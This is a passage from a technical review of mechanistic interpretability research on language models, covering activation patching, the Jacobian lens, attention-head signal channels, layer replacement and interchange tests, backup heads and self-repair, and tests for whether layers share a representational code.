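To find those heads, Kale and colleagues recorded how the copied stream changed each head's output, then added the changes from only eight heads to an otherwise normal recipient run. They also kept every head in the layer at its original output and measured how much of the effect remained.

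| Model | Effect reproduced by eight heads | Effect left with all heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | About 100% | About 0% |
| Granite-H | 69–75% | About 0% |
| Nano | 93–96% | 36–39% |

The eight heads, chosen on separate examples, beat every random set of eight that the researchers tried. Nano has a later attention layer that can also use the key, which probably explains the remaining effect. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the donor run removed most of the key's effect, so the heads look Alice up in the recipient's facts instead of passing on a result from the donor.

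Some hybrids have a second route through the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory in those layers with one in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location by 1.3 to 2.7 but did not change the model's first choice. In Nemotron-H, skipping the last attention layer's update at the final token raised the share of stories in which the new location was the first choice by 22 percentage points.

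The architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model has this second route. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 uses it, but the 12B model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make the 9B model doesn't. In Nemotron-H, the route works when the answers are places, but not in a version of the task with numbers. A test of whether the key keeps its effect after layer 40 could therefore give different results for two tasks in the same model.

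### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a set of internal representations that a model can report on and use flexibly. They read these with the Jacobian lens, which uses a separate matrix for each layer l:

J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

The lens multiplies an activation at layer l by the matrix J_l, then applies the logit lens to the result. Each entry of J_l is the average effect of a small change in one number at layer l on one number in the final stream.

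In the earlier toy model with the stream (c, n, y), layer 2 adds c to y. Between the layers, the Jacobian lens includes what layer 2 normally does next, so J turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1). The lens then reads y = 1, while the logit lens reads y = 0.

At each layer l, each word has its own direction, J_lᵀu, where u is the word's row in the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for activations that combine a few of these directions with positive coefficients. According to *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), they found attention heads that relay J-space content from one token position to another. They chose these heads based on the heads' weights and ablated them at every position. Mazaheri argues that this method doesn't distinguish relaying content between positions from writing it at the same position.

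The lens can't establish that all layers share one code, though the term "global workspace" may suggest they do. J_l differs between layers, so the lens could find "garden" at both layer 10 and layer 20 even if its directions at those layers were perpendicular.

Mazaheri tested how information gets into this readable form. The information may already be present at the position where the model needs it, with some gate letting it in, or attention may have to bring it there. Each prompt contained a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that assigned letters to languages. One version asked for the letter of the passage's language, while a control asked whether the passage contained a question mark.

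In Qwen3.6-27B, a single linear probe at the end of the prompt could identify the passage's language well above chance, both when the question required the language and in the control. But copying in activations from a passage in another language had by far the largest effect on the lens around layer 39 of 64, at least 17 times the effect at any earlier depth, excluding the few layers just before it. Patching only layer 39's attention output reproduced about 85% of the effect of patching the residual stream. This attention output moved 16.5 times as much of the language signal when the question required the language as in the control.

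These results fit the second explanation better, though a gate could still control the amount that attention brings in. Mazaheri also measured how highly the lens ranked the language's name rather than whether the activation belonged to J-space, and the two measures correlated at only 0.24.

The lens reading was also a poor predictor of the effect on the answer in this experiment. Mazaheri patched the whole stream, the attention output and one head's output at layer 39. The three patches moved the lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another. The donor's language should make the model choose the letter that the recipient's table assigns to that language, so this is also a test of recombination. The stream patch produced that letter in 29 of 80 cases, the attention patch in one and the head patch in none. On a continuous measure, the largest effect on the answer was 7.4 times the smallest.

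Part of the stream's effect runs through the direction the lens identifies. Removing that direction lowered the rate of donor-based answers by 11 to 19 percentage points at layer 39, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. At least half of the effect remained, so the stream must carry other information that affects the answers. Mazaheri didn't use path patching, which would help identify where that information goes.

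Results for single heads need particular caution. On a second task, in which the model tracks objects as they change places, Mazaheri repeated the patches with four random pairings of donors and recipients. Between 15 and 23 of the 42 components had significant effects in each pairing, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the components whose results varied between pairings were individual heads.

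He and Wu name the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe as a target for their own method, but they haven't tested it.

### Similar signals from different heads

A head can receive a signal and ignore it because the head reads only certain directions in the stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these directions in the weights of GPT-2 small. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly one head's output matrix W₁ connects to a later head's input matrix W₂:

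‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

The score for whole heads was too noisy to pick out pairs known to interact, so Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. A few components then stood out. One component of head 6 in layer 8 connected to head 9 in layer 9 far more strongly than the other 63 did.

These heads help the model complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier heads reduce the later head's attention to "John", so that it copies "Mary". Removing the most strongly connected component of an earlier head usually weakened this preference by 7–14%. The signal seems to represent a name's position rather than which name it is. The researchers could make the later head avoid either the first or the second name by scaling a vector along one such direction.

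Merullo and colleagues found channels of one or two dimensions for signals that affect a later head's queries and values, but not for signals that affect its keys. A narrow channel would explain why a large signal can have no effect on a particular head. If the signal is a pair of numbers and the head reads only the first, then (1, 5) has the same effect on it as (1, 0), and (0, 5) has no effect.

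*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces these signals in individual prompts. Whenever a head attends strongly to a token, the method splits the outputs of earlier components along the directions the head uses to match queries with keys. It then removes the most important pieces one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend to that token.

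In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone. Four heads write a signal to "Kelly" that the researchers automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9 in layer 9 then attends to "Kelly". This is good evidence that several heads can supply the same information to a single head.

It is weaker evidence that the four heads' outputs are alike in general. The method keeps only the part of each output that the reader uses, and any two vectors projected onto the same direction become parallel. For example, (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but both become (1, 0) when projected onto the first coordinate. The heads' outputs could still differ in the part that another reader uses. The labels also came from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive.

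The same attention head can also rely on different signals for the same task. Head 9 in layer 9 identifies the correct name whether it comes first or second in the sentence, but the combined signals it receives in the two word orders have a negative cosine with each other. Copying the signal from one word order to the other could therefore push attention the wrong way, even though the site, head and task are the same.

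Franco and colleagues compared traces for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The traces used many of the same components, and they grouped first by word order and then by language. This suggests that here, too, some signals are common to all four languages and others are specific to one.

### Success through a dormant path

A patch can also work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises this objection to patches along chosen directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, and a later layer adds it to the output score y.

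A researcher now patches from a positive run, (1, 0), into a negative one, (−1, 0).

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | y |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The direction (1, 1) combines the first number, which varies with sentiment but has no effect on y, and the second, which affects y but never varies. Patching along this direction changes the second number and so activates a dormant path. The difference in means is (2, 0), so adding it leaves y at 0. Methods that search for the direction with the largest patching effect are therefore more prone to this problem than the difference in means. So is a map between layers if it is fitted to maximise the effect on the output instead of to predict activations.

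Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the 2023 paper defines an illusion too broadly, because its definition also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in real models to how that team trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply doesn't rule out the possibility in the toy example, but it means that a suspicious-looking patch isn't necessarily misleading. It is a warning sign when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, as in the table, but this can also happen when the direction carries a real signal that another part of the activation counteracts. Researchers can distinguish these cases by checking whether the part of the activation that drives the output also differs between positive and negative reviews in ordinary, unpatched runs.

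## Whether layers or heads can stand in for one another

Most of the experiments so far move a signal and leave the model's weights unchanged. Testing whether two layers or two heads are interchangeable requires moving the weights. Garcia's two tests for whole layers, replacement and interchange, can give very different results for the same pair.

### Replacement and interchange

Let M be the original model. Write M(i ← j) for the model after layer j's weights overwrite layer i's, and M(i ↔ j) for the model in which the two layers trade places. Garcia's distances are

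d_replace(i, j) = max( KL(M ‖ M(i ← j)), KL(M ‖ M(j ← i)) )

d_interchange(i, j) = KL(M ‖ M(i ↔ j))

where KL is again averaged over a set of texts. The maximum means that the worse of the two copying directions counts.

Suppose two neighbouring layers add g₁ and g₂ to the stream x. In the normal order, the result is

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

If each layer ignores what the other adds, this becomes x + g₁(x) + g₂(x) in either order, so the interchange distance is zero. But copying layer 1 over layer 2 removes g₂ and adds g₁ twice. Here are two such pairs, with a stream that starts at (0, 0):

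| What the layers add | Normal | Swapped | Layer 1 copied over layer 2 | Layer 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

The layers that add (3, 0) and (0, 2) can trade places at no cost, though neither can do the other's work. The two layers that each add (1, 0) pass both tests, but deleting one still loses half the result because the model needs the same step twice. (In the three-number model used earlier, both tests fail, because layer 2 reads what layer 1 writes.)

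Interchange can also do more damage than replacement when the match is only approximate, because it disturbs two places in the network instead of one. Garcia trained two models with 152 million parameters from scratch. In the one with rotary position embedding, the median ratio of interchange to replacement distance was 0.35 for neighbouring layers but 1.16 for layers three apart. Garcia also claims that interchange distance never exceeded replacement distance in any combination tested, but the median of 1.16 contradicts this.

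### Layer pairs in GPT-2 Medium

Garcia measures the distances in nats. At 0.05 nats, the altered model gives the original model's likely continuations about 5% less probability per token, on a geometric average.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and Garcia tested replacement on all 276 pairs, using 100 prompts. Eighteen pairs have distances below 0.05 nats, and 98 are below 0.10. Layers 4 and 5 are the closest, at 0.036, and most pairs within layers 3 to 12 are below 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about the first and last layers. It reports distances above 2.0 for every pair that includes either of them, but it also puts 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs below 0.10, and those 22 would have to include the pair formed by the last two layers.

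A small replacement distance might only mean that the replaced component matters little to the model. One can check this by comparing the effect of replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour to the effect of removing it. Garcia reports the numbers for layers 4 and 5 in separate parts of the paper, as increases in perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token; lower is better).

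| Place in the network | Layer deleted | Neighbour's weights copied in |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | +5.6% | +5.5% |
| Layer 5 | +5.1% | +6.6% |

Replacing a layer's weights with a copy of its neighbour's is about as bad as removing the layer. So there is little evidence that one layer can substitute for the other, even for the closest pair in the model.

Replacing both layer 4 and layer 5 with the average of their weights is far worse, with a distance of 1.85 nats. Garcia attributes this to a region of poor solutions between the two sets of weights. The arbitrary coordinates inside heads may also contribute. For example, if one head multiplies its input by 1 twice and another multiplies it by −1 twice, both leave the input unchanged, but their averaged weights are both 0, so the averaged head outputs 0.

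### Removing three layers

Garcia also used the distances to decide which layers to remove from larger models. Each layer's score is the distance to its closest partner, and Garcia removed the layers with the lowest scores first. The table gives the rise in perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text after removing three layers. SLEB is an existing method that removes one layer at a time, and the version used here rescores the remaining layers after each removal.

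| Basis for choosing the layers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange distance | +10.2% | +40.3% |
| Replacement distance | +48.1% | +39.1% |
| SLEB | +11.2% | +28.3% |
| Random choice | +17.2% | +40.4% |
| Block Influence | +20.3% | +489.5% |
| Centred kernel alignment | +24.3% | Not listed |

In Qwen3-8B, interchange distance is by far the better guide for choosing layers, and replacement distance does much worse than a random choice. But Garcia got the 10.2% result by choosing only among layers 15 to 21. A more spread-out choice by interchange distance gave 15.3%, which is close to the random result. The paper's stated rule should start with layer 25 or 26, the pair with the lowest interchange distance, but both choices include layer 17 instead, so neither seems to follow the rule.

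In Llama-3.1-8B the two distances tie, and neither beats the random choice. The tie is surprising at first because Llama's layers look much more replaceable than Qwen's. In Llama, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs have a replacement distance below 0.05 nats, whereas none of the 102 pairs tested in Qwen is below 0.10. Yet removing three layers chosen by interchange distance degrades Llama about four times as much as Qwen.

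The layers that each add (1, 0) suggest an explanation. In Llama, layers 11 and 12 have a replacement distance of only 0.005 nats, but deleting layer 11 raises perplexity by 9.2%, or about 0.09 nats per token. The two figures come from different texts and aren't quite the same measure, but a gap that wide suggests that layer 12's weights can perform most of layer 11's computation, and that this computation has to happen twice. This is the best evidence in Garcia's results that one layer can substitute for another.

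Interchange distance has a different weakness as a guide to removal, because two layers can commute even when a layer's own contribution is essential, as with the layers that add (3, 0) and (0, 2). Garcia argues that the contributions of commuting layers are nearly independent, so removing the smaller one loses little beyond that layer's own contribution, but acknowledges that the link to safe removal is empirical. The evidence for that link is mixed. Across layer pairs in Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation with damage from removal is 0.784 for replacement distance and 0.624 for interchange distance. Replacement distance is therefore the better predictor overall, even though the few layers it ranks as safest are a poor choice. Garcia counts a correlation of −0.229 for replacement distance in GPT-2 Medium as support, but the negative sign means that removal tended to do more damage for closer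 pairs.

### Similar activations and safe removal

Block Influence and centred kernel alignment (CKA) choose layers by looking at activations and never check the output. Block Influence is

1 − cos(h_in, h_out)

where h_in and h_out are the stream before and after a layer. CKA compares two layers by whether they treat the same texts as similar to one another.

A layer can have a very low Block Influence score and still be important. If the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the score is only about 0.001, but later layers may depend on that vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, using Block Influence to select three layers for removal (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity almost sixfold. In Qwen3-8B, both activation measures did worse than the random choice. When only one layer was removed from Qwen, however, layer 17 was the choice under both Block Influence and interchange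 distance, and removing it raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

Accuracy on one kind of task can also fall sharply when perplexity rises only slightly. Without layer 17, Qwen's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%. Its accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, barely changed.

Garcia's study is a preprint by one author, and the inconsistencies above are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on its exact figures. In a rerun of the Qwen comparison with the same evaluation settings, the degradation from removing five layers by Block Influence was 137.7% instead of 259.8%. The interchange and replacement results hardly changed.

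### Reordering, skipping and repeating layers

An earlier study tried more drastic changes. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, took Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and changed how the middle layers run. They compared these variants on standard benchmarks, from least to most harmful:

1. Run the middle layers in parallel on the same input, average their outputs, and feed the result back in, three times over. Running them in a random order did almost as little damage.
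2. Run them in reverse order.
3. Run them in parallel once.
4. Skip them.
5. Replace each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

Performance declined gradually under every change except the copies of the centre layer, which soon reduced the model to random guessing. The middle layers can therefore be reordered with only a gradual loss, but they don't all do the same work. If they did, the copies would have been harmless. The copies probably do more damage than skipping layers because they add the centre layer's contribution to the stream repeatedly, like the (6, 0) in the table above.

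Sun and colleagues' results are compatible with the low replacement distances Garcia reports in Llama-3.1-8B. Garcia replaces one layer with its neighbour, while Sun and colleagues replace up to all but the outermost layers with a single layer that may be a dozen positions away.

The effect of reordering layers also depends on the task. Skipping layers, reversing their order or running them in parallel hurt performance most on arithmetic word problems and much less on common-sense questions. A calculation may need one layer's result before the next layer can start.

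Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that a middle layer can still do something useful when some of what earlier layers usually add to its input is missing or arrives late. The skip connection delivers the rest of the stream unchanged, so most of the input is close to what the layer normally receives. They also found high cosine similarity between activations at different middle layers, but whole activations have a large common component that can produce high similarity on its own. None of the tests tracks a particular concept.

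More recent methods choose a different path through the layers for each input. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) builds paths that can skip or repeat layers, and reports that these paths almost always keep the earliest layers. In small pretrained models, the paths mostly skip a narrow band of middle layers and repeat late ones, while in larger models the pattern is less regular. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) finds that one input can have several valid paths, many of them shorter than the standard one, and that some correct the model's mistakes. If a search tries enough paths for one question, a few may reach the right answer by luck. The 2026 paper's method, PoLAR, is a stricter test because it must predict a path from the input, and it still outperformed the ordinary model on the benchmarks tried.

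Repeating layers can help even without any prediction. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice raised accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. This block was the best of those tried, and the result comes from one model and one benchmark. The paper also reports that accuracy collapses when a skipped or repeated segment crosses a boundary near layer 6. This agrees well with Garcia, who found that removing layer 6 alone from the same model raises perplexity by 73.9%.

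The two studies agree less about the late layers. Skipping layers after layer 25 left accuracy on MMLU-Pro roughly unchanged, while Garcia's replacement-guided choice of layers 28, 31 and 32 raised perplexity by 48.1%. The late layers probably matter more for the exact probabilities of the next token than for choosing among a few listed answers, so whether a layer is dispensable would depend on what the researcher measures.

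### Four claims about attention heads

Researchers sometimes call heads "redundant" without saying which of these claims they mean.

| Claim | Usual test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't need this head | Remove it and measure the loss | Whether other heads made up for it |
| Another head compensates for it | Remove it and see which later heads change | Whether the other head normally does that job |
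| Two heads behave alike | Compare their attention patterns or outputs | Whether the model uses them in the same way |
| One head's weights work in another's place | Copy the weights and compare with removal | Whether the copy works on other texts |

Only the last claim is about interchangeability, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example of compensation comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name, and the model's performance fell much less than expected. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of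 Chinchilla 7B, which they called the Hydra effect.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple formula for the size of this self-repair, following work by Rushing and Nanda (2024):

change in output ≈ −(head's direct effect) + self-repair

A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the output score. If a head adds 3 and the score falls by only 2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is 1.

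Some of that can happen without any other head. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the final normalisation. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the answer's score is the first number after the stream is rescaled to length 1. The score is then 4/5 = 0.8. If a head contributed (3, 0), removing it leaves (1, 3). Dividing by the old length would give a score of 1/5 = 0.2, but the new length is 3.16, so the score is 0.32. Normalisation has repaired about a fifth of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attributed another part to a few neurons that normally erase some of the head's signal and erase less when the signal is gone.

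*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes this second idea much further and argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition that was already there in the intact model. These two invented cases have the same self-repair of 1:

| Second head | Score with head A, which adds 3 | Score without head A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup that adds 1 only when A is gone | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| An opponent that subtracts a third of what A adds | 2 | 0 | 2 |

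A backup starts to do a job that A did before, while an opponent keeps doing the same thing but has less to subtract. In the name task, the paper identified seven heads that changed in proportion to the size of the intervention, all of them opponents. It also cites Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, the total push against the predicted token is typically seven times the total push for it. With that much opposition in a normal run, some of the loss from removing a head will nearly always come back.

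*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from the context were removed one at a time, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress a copied token did so less. By the tenth removal, almost none of the suppression remained.

The same paper tested what triggers the backup heads by leaving the retrieval heads in place and subtracting their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads' own contributions hardly changed, though they had risen when the retrieval heads were removed completely. The backup heads must therefore be responding to more than a missing vector in their input. Some other component must respond first and pass on the change, so this kind of compensation also depends on the route.

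*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how easily a search can miss backup heads. Leaving out the three name movers, it ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by how much removing each one hurts the intact model. This separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. The second result is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Wang and colleagues had originally found the backups by removing the name movers. *HydraHead* (2026), which selects heads by their measured effects, also warns that testing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of any head that has a backup.

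Compensation can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* tracked one name mover in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) during extra training on the name task. Self-repair for this head increased steadily. The paper suggests that the training recruited more backup heads, possibly because it used dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, but leaves this for further work.

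Even a true backup head isn't evidence that two heads can be swapped. The backup uses its own weights in its own layer, and it must be in a later layer than the head it compensates for, because removing a head doesn't change the input to heads in the same or earlier layers. The backup may also do something quite different on texts where the main head is irrelevant.

### Heads that attend to the same words

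Heads with similar attention patterns can also affect task performance differently. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) picked the five heads in each of three models that attend most strongly from the end of the prompt to the correct name, as name movers do. Xu replaced their outputs with averages and compared the change in accuracy with the average change for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

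| Model | Original accuracy | Change without the five heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 points | +2.7 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 points | −9.6 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 points | −0.5 points |

The chosen heads clearly matter only in OLMoE. In OLMo, the gap between the chosen and random heads is within the spread of the random results, and Pythia does slightly better without the chosen heads. So a head's attention pattern doesn't show what the model uses it for, and finding the same pattern in two models is weak evidence that the heads have the same role.

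The word "redundant" is also used loosely for Pythia. Removing five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered performance by 33 points. Removing only the name-mover-like heads improved performance, but removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, which suggests that the groups partly compensate for each other. Xu describes the two groups as a redundant late route, alongside an earlier route made of heads that attend to the previous token. But removing the early heads lowered performance by 82 points even with the late heads in place. That drop would have been small if either route were enough on its own.

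### One head's weights in another layer

Garcia's paper includes one of the few direct tests of whether a head's weights work in another layer. The test uses five pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium that are close by replacement distance, such as layers 4 and 5. For each of the 16 heads in one layer, Garcia replaced the query, key, value and output weights with those of a head in the other layer. All 80 replacements changed the output by less than 0.005 nats.

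Garcia concludes that the similarity between these layers is spread evenly across their heads. A simpler explanation is that removing any one of the model's 384 heads would make little difference, so almost anything could replace it. Garcia doesn't report what happens when the head is deleted instead of replaced, so we can't tell which explanation is right. For whole layers, copying layer 4 over layer 5 was no better than deleting layer 5, which gives some reason to doubt Garcia's conclusion.

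The paper also notes that head 14 had the smallest effect in three of the five pairs, and suggests that it may have the same general function in nearby layers. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 14 in one layer has no special relationship to head 14 in the next. Two of the three pairs also share a layer, and the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Relocated heads in a vision model

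*Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (Druzhinin, 2026) reports the most thorough test of moving heads, which used an image model. The model, SegFormer-B5, was trained to separate people from the background of a photo, and its third stage has 40 blocks with 200 attention heads in total. Druzhinin moved heads to the block before or after their own, 390 moves in all, and compared each move with dropping the head. The measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is 1 when the predicted regions match the true ones exactly.

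Moving a head worked better than removing it in only 181 of the 390 cases. But many heads hardly affect the model's performance, so there was often little to preserve. When removing a head lowered mIoU by at least 0.00005, moving it was better in 38 of 42 cases. These effects are very small for a model that scores about 0.96. In a further control, relocated heads weren't always better than newly initialised ones, so some of the benefit may come from having any head there at all.

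For 24 heads, Druzhinin also tried training after the move. Training only the relocated head left mIoU slightly below its starting value on average, but also training the feed-forward block in front of it raised mIoU above that value in all 24 cases. Extra training may explain part of that gain, since in a separate comparison, a model whose heads all stayed in place improved from 0.9595 to 0.9604 after similar training.

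The clearest result concerns the preprocessing before each attention head. In SegFormer, a block normalises its input, merges neighbouring patches to shrink the image for the keys and values, then normalises again. Druzhinin gathered heads from many blocks into ten blocks and varied how much of this preprocessing the heads kept.

| Preprocessing for the relocated heads | Change in mIoU |
|---|---|
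| Each head keeps its original steps | 0 |
| Shared first normalisation | −0.0019 |
| Shared second normalisation | −0.0125 |
| Shared merging of patches | −0.0206 |
| The new block's own steps | −0.0227 |

These losses are hundreds of times larger than the effects of moving single heads. With the original preprocessing and three rounds of further training, Druzhinin ran 120 heads in 20 blocks instead of 40 with no measurable loss. However, no head moved more than four blocks, and fitting the heads into ten blocks caused a small loss. The study also has only one author and covers one model and one task, and Druzhinin had looked at the 572 test images repeatedly during development.

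Language models have no step that merges image patches, so the largest losses in the table may have no equivalent there. They do have a separate normalisation in each layer, with a learned gain for every coordinate. If W is a head's input matrix and γ the vector of gains, the head computes

W(γ ⊙ x) = (W diag(γ)) x

where x is the normalised stream before the gains and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose W is (1, 1) and x is (3, 0). With gains of (2, 1) the head reads 6, but in a layer with gains of (1, 2) it reads 3. A researcher can avoid this by multiplying the old gains into W and dividing by the new ones before moving the head. Garcia copied only the heads' own matrices, so each copied head in GPT-2 Medium read the stream through the gains of its new layer.

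## Tests that would show a shared code

A sentiment vector might work at both layer 10 and layer 20 of GPT2-XL for several reasons. The skip connection may carry one signal through both layers, or different components may write the same code at each. The layers may use different codes, with a map that converts one to the other, or the signal may act only through one later component. A researcher can separate these explanations by erasing the signal after layer 10 and measuring what remains at layer 20, then comparing the effect of copying the vector unchanged with that of converting it with a fitted map.

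| Hypothesis | Layer 20 after erasure at layer 10 | Raw or scaled copy | Mapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal copied forward | No signal | Works while its readers lie ahead | No better than scaled |
| Same code written afresh | Signal returns along the same direction | Works while its readers lie ahead | No better than scaled |
| Different codes linked by a map | Any signal has a different direction | Fails | Works, even for concepts left out of the fit |
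| Signal tied to one route | Either result | Fails once the reader has run | Fails, unless the map does the reader's work |

The best evidence for a shared code is that, after the concept signal is erased, later layers write it again along the same direction. Finding the same direction at both depths without erasure is not enough, because the skip connection preserves the direction of a signal that was written only once. Erasure tests how layers write the concept, while copying the signal to another layer tests how later components read it, so a shared code has to pass both tests.

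To detect a signal tied to one route, the researcher should also add layer 20's own direction and use path patching to deliver it to one later component at a time. If layer 20's own direction fails too, the moved direction's failure isn't evidence about whether the layers share a code. Real signals may also be partly copied and partly rewritten.

### Erasing the carried signal

After the erasure, the researcher should look for the signal with the probe and direction from ordinary runs, because a newly trained probe could find the concept along a different direction.

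*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) shows that decodability alone is weak evidence of a shared code. The researchers erased the direction for an object's spatial extent from the output of block 1 of a transformer. A probe could again predict the extent after the attention step in block 2, with an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure. They note that the network may have recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

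*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) also measured the direction of a "cross-term" in merged networks, an interaction between the changes that the merge combines. After the term was erased at depth 3 or 8, later layers rebuilt it to at least 99% of its original length, with a cosine of 0.99 to its original direction. The paper concludes that the network keeps rebuilding the term from other paths instead of storing it. Rewriting predicts this pattern, although the cross-term isn't a concept.

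Erasing a single direction may remove too little. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In one such model, Ouro, erasing a concept's direction during the second loop left all 42 answers intact, because later loops restored it. Erasing the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation left only 6 of the 42 intact. Erasing ten arbitrary directions left at least 87% of answers intact in every model tested. The loops use the same weights, so they could share a code more easily than two ordinary layers could.

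A very wide erasure can instead remove the information that later components would have used to write the concept again, which would make a rewritten code look like a copied one. Reporting results for both a narrow and a wide erasure at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the width.

The controls should also be directions similar in kind to the concept signal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added small vectors before various layers and compared how much the later layers transformed them. The later layers barely changed directions built from the model's token table. At seven of eight depths, they made the largest changes to the directions along which the residual stream varies most, after the part that feeds the output was removed. A random vector may therefore be a poor guide to how much of a concept signal should survive.

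### Apparent agreement from a flexible map

An unrestricted matrix can map almost any small set of vectors onto another. Suppose joy is (1, 0) and calm is (0, 1) at layer 10, and we pick their layer-20 targets at random, (5, 2) and (−1, 3). The matrix with those targets as its columns maps both concepts perfectly. The fit becomes informative only with a third concept. If that concept is (0.6, 0.8) at layer 10, the matrix maps it to (2.2, 3.6), which we can compare with its actual layer-20 vector. In GPT2-XL's residual stream, a matrix can perfectly fit up to 1,600 linearly independent vectors at once, so it could fit all 171 of Hollowell's emotions even if their names were shuffled at one of the layers.

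The result of a test also depends on the goal used to fit the map. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes fitting this layer to match the receiver's activations directly from fitting it to minimise errors in the final output. Fitting to the output favours any map that produces the right answer, even one that doesn't align the representations. For this reason, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommended maps with very little capacity, so that they would align representations without improving the model.

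Even simple maps can be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined small image networks and got high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspect that the maps produced activations that differed from the ones the receiver normally gets but gave similar results. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a one-way map can draw on directions that have no effect on the source network's behaviour. For example, a map from layer 20 to layer 10 could use a trace of sentiment that has no effect on anything after layer 20.

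Training two representations to agree can also raise a similarity score without making them interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used maths problems that models had solved in six languages. For each layer, they trained one sparse autoencoder in the usual way and another with an extra reward for similar features when the same problem appeared in different languages. The reward raised geometric similarity at nearly every layer of five models. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured the disruption to the output per feature swapped. The reward reduced this disruption at all 25 layers tested in two Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma.

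A map can also predict activations well but produce vectors that the receiving model can't use. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M whose outputs had a cosine of about 0.97 with the real activations. Replacing the larger model's activations with the mapped ones lowered its accuracy from 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the length of the mapped activations raised accuracy only to 0.8%, about the same as the 0.6% from activations mapped from the wrong question. Part of the high cosine may come from the component that all activations at a layer share.

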